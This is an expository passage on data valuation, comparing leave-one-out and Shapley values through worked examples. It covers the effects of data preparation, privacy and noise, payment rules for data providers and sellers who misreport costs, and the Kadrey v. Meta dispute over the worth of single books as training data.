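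Jahagirdar and colleagues propose replacing the validation set with the leave-one-out cross-validation score of a regularised least-squares model, which can be computed exactly with a shortcut like the one for linear regression. Their method often found wrong labels better than the usual approach. However, it scores the model only on the population the training data came from, so it cannot show that a source comes from the wrong population.

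Repeated trimming also overfits the validation set, because every round selects on the same items.

### The effect of preparing the data

Choices made before training can also change the values. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in nine tabular datasets. They handled the gaps in 12 standard ways, such as filling in the average or dropping incomplete rows, and then computed leave-one-out values, Banzhaf values and two kinds of Shapley value.

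Every method's rankings changed with the treatment of missing entries. The formal test for this is easy to pass because it only requires two rankings to be related but not identical. The size of the changes is more informative. In one comparison of Shapley values on the same data, the rank correlation between two treatments was only 0.32. Leave-one-out values also shifted substantially, including those of records with no missing entries.

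Naggita and LaChance also examined which groups lose data in trimming. Removing the lowest-valued 20% made the classes less balanced in most datasets. In a set of climate simulations, 91.3% of which had succeeded, Shapley methods gave the failures lower values. In German credit records, removing low-valued data by Shapley value tended to reduce the share of women. Removal by leave-one-out value generally changed that share less, possibly because the values were closer to random.

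One recommendation is to publish a short record, called a *DValCard*, with any set of data values. It describes the data, the preparation steps, the valuation method, the performance measure and the ethical risks. The record would let readers see which choices the values depend on, though it would not make the values more stable.

### Privacy limits the effect of one record

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a computation's results reveal little about any one person's record. In the definition that *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* uses, a randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O,

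$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If M is the training procedure, the privacy guarantee limits the leave-one-out value, because that value is the difference between results on two datasets that differ by one record. For a model with an average accuracy of 90%, ignoring δ, removing one record can lower the average by at most 90 × (1 − e^(−ε)) points. This limit is 0.9 points when ε is 0.01. When ε is 1, it is 57 points, which rules out very little.

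In practice, private training makes small values hard to measure even when the formal limit is loose. The usual method caps each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step to hide the effect of any single record. Averaging over many runs would reduce the noise, but each run on the same records weakens the overall privacy guarantee.

Publishing the values can expose people, because a large value may reveal that someone's record was in the training data and was unusual. Adding enough noise to hide the largest possible value often obscures the differences among ordinary values.

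A source with many records is less affected. If ε covers one record and δ is zero, the guarantee weakens to 2,000ε for a hospital with 2,000 records, so the value of the hospital's data may still be measurable.

### Reducing the noise

Scores vary between training runs, so each model needs to be trained several times. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, the difference between two averages of r runs has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/r). Reducing this to 0.05 points, enough to detect an effect of 0.1, takes 72 runs of each model. With 16 sources, that is 1,224 runs for the full model and the 16 models that each leave out one source. Every value depends on the full model's score, so running that model more often is more efficient. Training it 180 times and each of the others 45 times gives the same precision with 900 runs.

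More runs do not make up for a small validation set. The analyst should score both models on the same items, which cancels most of the chance variation from the choice of items. If two models are each 90% accurate and are scored on separate sets of 1,000 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points, compared with 0.45 in the paired example. A utility that changes smoothly, such as the loss, also reflects effects too small to flip an answer.

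Estimating the effect on a group requires enough validation items from that group. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that only the cases used to calculate a measure count towards its precision. In the children's hospital example, 1,000 validation patients would include 50 children. If the models disagree on a fifth of them, the standard error for children is 6.3 points, so a 10-point loss would be less than two standard errors. For that loss to reach two standard errors, the validation set would need 80 children, or 1,600 patients in total.

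Each value should come with a confidence interval, and a cautious analyst removes a source only if the whole interval is below zero. With many sources, the usual interval of two standard errors is too narrow. If 16 sources have no effect, at least one of them will have an interval entirely below zero about a third of the time. Using three standard errors cuts this to about 2%.

The last check, as before, is to compare the original model with one trained without any of the removed sources, using a fresh test set. This is often much easier than valuing each source, because removing several sources has a larger effect than removing one. If the two models disagree on 10% of items and the true gain is 1 point, 4,000 test items are enough for the gain to reach two standard errors.

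## Using the values to divide payments

An analyst deciding whether to discard a source needs only the sign of its value, measured with all the other sources in place, but a buyer dividing payments needs an amount of money for every provider. The buyer must be able to afford the total, and each provider must be willing to supply the data for the amount offered.

Suppose each point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the team with four providers, and the team pays each provider its leave-one-out value. The near-copies A and B both have a value of zero, so neither provider gets anything, even though the team would lose 30 points of accuracy if both withdrew. D has a value of −4, so it would owe the team $4,000 for supplying its data. It makes sense to discard D's data, but no provider would agree to pay that.

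The buyer also has to work out how much money an improvement in accuracy is worth. Azcoitia and colleagues think the buyer is best placed to do this, and cite an estimate by eBay that a 15% improvement in its recommendation system raised revenue by 6%. Dividing that money among the providers is harder.

### The conditions for a fair division

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions of fairness. Leave-one-out values meet three of them: equal payment for interchangeable data, no payment for data that never make a difference, and additivity, which requires the payment for two uses of the data to equal the sum of the payments for each. They fail the fourth, efficiency, which requires the payments to add up to the gain. The four providers would receive $6,000 in total for a gain worth $36,000, leaving $30,000 undivided. The complementary providers F and G would receive $40,000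 for a gain worth $20,000, so the buyer would pay $20,000 more than the gain is worth.

Multiplying every value by the same factor to make the payments reach the right total doesn't solve the problem. For the four providers, the factor is 6, so C would get $60,000 for data that add 10 points, D would owe $24,000, and A and B would still get nothing. Rescaling also breaks additivity, because the factor usually differs between two uses of the same data. If the values sum to zero, no factor works, and if the sum is negative, rescaling reverses every sign.

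### Sixteen taxi companies

Azcoitia and colleagues tested leave-one-out on Chicago taxi records as a rule for dividing the price of a demand forecast among the companies whose past rides were used to make it. They treated the 15 largest companies separately and combined all the smaller ones into a sixteenth. They trained a standard time-series model on the pooled rides and scored its forecast for a later period by how closely the forecast's shape matched actual demand.

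For the city as a whole, the companies had little reason to pool their data, because each could forecast demand with over 96% accuracy alone. Pooling was more useful in some individual districts, where there were fewer rides. The researchers set aside 27 of Chicago's 77 districts because even the pooled data gave poor forecasts there. In 26 of the remaining 50, pooling improved on the companies' separate forecasts by at least 20% on average. The researchers computed exact Shapley values and leave-one-out values for all 16 companies in those 26 districts.

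The two sets of values were loosely related, with an R² of 0.38 (a correlation of about 0.6). The table shows the results for district 15, in percentage points of forecast accuracy.

| Company | Share of rides | Shapley value | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 37.9% | 16.4 | −1.2 |
| 14 | 34.0% | 16.7 | −0.9 |
| 13 | 18.1% | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.4% | 2.3 | 0.4 |
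| The other 11 | 6.1% | 13.0 | −0.9 |
| All 16 | 100% | 77.5 | −1.3 |

The leave-one-out values sum to less than zero, although the pooled data produced a useful forecast. If the buyer paid only the companies with positive values, in proportion to those values, companies 13, 1 and 10 would share all the money and the two largest companies would get nothing. Company 10 supplied 1.4% of the rides but would get 24% of the money, compared with 3% of the money under the Shapley value.

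Removing companies 6 and 14 because of their negative values would discard about 72% of the rides, and removing all nine companies with negative values would discard 77%. Azcoitia and colleagues did not report how the forecast would change without companies 6 and 14. They probably had the figure, since an exact Shapley calculation for 16 companies needs a forecast from every subset.

The negative values have at least two possible explanations. One is that the companies' data overlap. In each district, at least one company could forecast nearly as well alone as all of them could together, so the others could make up for the loss of almost any company. Another is chance. In another district, a spike in rides from a single concert largely explained the forecast's unusually low accuracy, and an event like that could easily shift a score by a point. Company 6 had a value of −1.2 in district 15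 but 8.7 in district 17, where it supplied 56% of the rides.

Paying by the number of rides did not match the Shapley values well either, because it gave large companies more than their Shapley share and small ones less. The researchers reached similar conclusions with more than 65 million rides in New York, from 33 companies in 261 districts. Pooling helped most in the smallest districts, and neither the number of rides nor the leave-one-out value was a good guide to the Shapley value.

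### Objections to the Shapley value as a standard

Azcoitia and colleagues call leave-one-out inaccurate because it disagrees with the Shapley value, their chosen baseline. That disagreement alone doesn't show which method is better. Company 6's leave-one-out value of −1.2 is the relevant figure for a buyer deciding whether to renew only that company's contract. The stronger evidence in this study against basing payments on leave-one-out is that the values don't add up to a total a buyer could sensibly divide.

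The Shapley value has problems of its own as a price. It averages over thousands of collections that the buyer will never use, and the result can depend on how the analyst scores the smallest of them, as Diehl and Wilson showed with linear regression. It gives a share to anyone who submits a copy of someone else's data. It also takes so much computation that Azcoitia and colleagues had to estimate the values for Chicago's 4,968 individual drivers from a small sample of the possible orders.

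The Shapley value also doesn't account for what providers would accept. In the four-provider example, it pays A and B $15,000 each. If each would sell for $1,000, a buyer who needs only one of them would not pay $30,000 for both. If A's data cost $20,000 to collect, A would refuse $15,000. So the Shapley value suits partners who have already agreed to pool their data and want to divide the proceeds. Azcoitia and colleagues use it this way, to split a bid that the buyer has already made. It is less suitable for setting a price between a buyer and competing sellers.

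### Sellers who misreport their costs

Leave-one-out payments also give sellers a reason to misreport their costs, as Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) prove in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*. In their model, sharing more data costs a seller more, for example in collecting the data or losing privacy, and only the seller knows how much. A platform asks sellers for their costs, then chooses how much data each one shares to maximise the buyers' gains minus the reported costs.

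Let G be the buyers' total gain from the amounts the platform chooses. The leave-one-out payment to seller j is

$$P_j^{\text{LOO}} = G(\hat{c}_j) - G(\infty),$$

where ĉ_j is the cost that j reports, and reporting an infinite cost is the same as being absent. Suppose j reports its true cost and then raises the figure slightly. The platform takes a little less data from j. The payment falls by as much as j saves in costs, so this part cancels out. But the platform also changes how much it takes from the other sellers. Any resulting change in the buyers' gain goes into j's payment, while the other sellers bear the costs. Unless the other sellers' amounts stay the same, j can therefore earn more by reporting a false cost.

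In a small example, two sellers have interchangeable data. A total of s units is worth 12s − s²/2 thousand dollars to the buyer, and supplying x units costs a seller x²/2 thousand dollars. If both sellers report honestly, the platform takes 4 units from each, which together are worth $64,000 to the buyer. With only one seller, it would take 6 units, worth $54,000. Each seller's leave-one-out payment is the difference, $10,000, which leaves a profit of $2,000 after its $8,000 cost.

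If one seller claims its costs are twice as high, the platform takes 2.4 units from it and 4.8 from the other. The table shows the effect on that seller, in thousands of dollars.

| Reported cost | True cost of data supplied | Leave-one-out payment | Profit | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Doubled | 2.88 | 6.48 | 3.60 | 12.96 | 10.08 |

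Under leave-one-out payments, a seller profits most by reporting double its true cost. This works because the other seller replaces much of the missing data. The misreport reduces the total surplus, which is the buyer's gain minus both sellers' true costs, from 48 to about 46.

The last two columns use the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* payment, a standard rule from auction theory. It starts with the leave-one-out payment and adds the costs that seller j's presence saves the others:

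$$P_j^{\text{VCG}} = P_j^{\text{LOO}} + K_{-j}(\infty) - K_{-j}(\hat{c}_j),$$

where K₋ⱼ is the other sellers' total reported cost. In the example, the other seller's cost falls from 18 to 8 when this seller takes part, which adds 10 to the payment. Honest reporting is now the most profitable choice. The seller's profit of 12 is exactly the amount by which its presence raises the buyer's gain minus all the sellers' costs. That is also a leave-one-out value, with overall benefit as the utility instead of model performance. So the flaw in leave-one-out payments here is that they ignore the other sellers' costs, not that they use marginal contributions.

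Fan and colleagues compare this with a payment rule by the economist Roger Myerson. Myerson's payment is the smallest that keeps sellers honest and leaves them no worse off for taking part, and it equals the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment when the platform can choose any amounts. Neither rule gives the sellers the whole gain. In the example, the two sellers get 40 of the 64, and the buyer keeps the rest. For several buyers, Fan and colleagues show that the payments can be split so that no buyer loses, as long as data sources are worth no more together than separately, which excludes complementary sources.

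Shapley payments do not guarantee honesty either. In the example, each seller receives 32, which leaves the buyer with no gain, and a seller could increase its profit by understating its costs, though only by about 0.03.

The proof for leave-one-out payments assumes that the buyers' gains are public knowledge, that only the sellers' costs are private, that gains and costs change smoothly with the amount of data, and that no outside limit restricts the amounts. The last assumption rules out one of the paper's own examples, a mixture of training text for a language model, in which the shares must add up to 100%. The proof also doesn't cover sellers who lie about the data itself, for instance by submitting copies. Still, the sellers' reason for misreporting their costs doesn't seem to depend on fine details, so anyone running a real data market should probably expect it.

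### One book among millions

The argument that a single source is worth almost nothing has already come up in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on pirated copies of their books. Meta relied on fair use, a defence in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weighing this defence consider how the copying affects the market for the original work, and the authors argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training data.

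Meta replied that no such market could exist, because a single book is worth too little. An expert witness for the company put one book's effect on standard benchmarks at less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise", according to *Meta AI Books* (2025), a repost of a Futurism article. The article also quotes Meta's argument that none of the authors' works had "economic value, individually, as training data". Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) adds that authors usually hold the relevant rights themselves, so licensing books would take hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, each costing more than the book would be worth to Meta.

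A collection of books can be very valuable even when each book's leave-one-out value is near zero. Suppose n interchangeable books raise a model's score by 10n/(n + 10,000) points, and each point is worth $10 million to the developer. With 90,000 books, the gain is 9 points, worth $90 million.

| | Per book | All 90,000 books |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value | $100 | $9 million |
| Shapley value (an equal share) | $1,000 | $90 million |

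The values are small for two reasons. Dividing any gain among 90,000 books leaves little for each, even when the shares add up to the total. Leave-one-out values are another ten times smaller, because the model can learn most of what is in any one book from the other 89,999. Similarly, in the taxi data, seven randomly chosen drivers out of 4,968 were enough, on average, to reproduce the shape of the city's demand with 95% accuracy, so removing almost any single driver would barely change the forecast, even though there would be no forecast without drivers.

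The expert's figure also can't be used to determine whether a book is worth a little or nothing. In the example, an effect of 0.06 points would be worth $600,000, so a book whose effect is known only to be smaller than that could be worth $1,000 or nothing. Effects this small are usually hard to distinguish from random variation in training and testing. Experiments that remove books as a group are more informative. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model without the books in the Pile, its question-answering scores fell by 2.7%.

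*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that Meta's claim about low marginal value ignores collective licences, in which publishers obtain their authors' consent and negotiate for many books at once. It also cites Meta's internal documents as evidence that a licensing market already existed. One, from June 2024, set a goal of licensing 10–20% of the text for Llama 4, and another estimated that OpenAI was spending more than $230 million a year on licensed data. Meta answered that licences could never supply the tens of trillions of words and word fragments it needed, and that publishers often lacked the necessary rights.

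Under a collective licence, the buyer values the members' data as a single unit. If one organisation represented all 90,000 books in the example, its leave-one-out value would be $90 million, ten times the sum of its members' separate values. Providers with overlapping data earn more under leave-one-out payments by negotiating together, but providers with complementary data, such as F and G, earn more by negotiating separately, since each can claim the whole gain.

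Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on fair use, but not because the books were worthless. In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he held that it did not matter whether a market for licensing books as training data existed. The copyright owner in any fair use case loses the fee for the use in dispute, so treating that loss as market harm would decide every case in the owner's favour. The law therefore does not count it when the copying serves a sufficiently new purpose.

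Judge Chhabria was sceptical of Meta's economic argument. In his order, he described books as especially valuable training data because they are long, consistent and usually well written, and noted that Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Even if one book was worth too little to justify a negotiation, he thought developers would presumably want to license many books at once, and he found it "hard to believe" that publishers would not soon start acquiring the rights to sell such licences.

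Meta won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that AI-generated books would compete with theirs, a different kind of harm that Chhabria considered a far more promising argument. The ruling covers only the 13 authors and did not decide their separate claim that Meta had also distributed books to others while downloading them.
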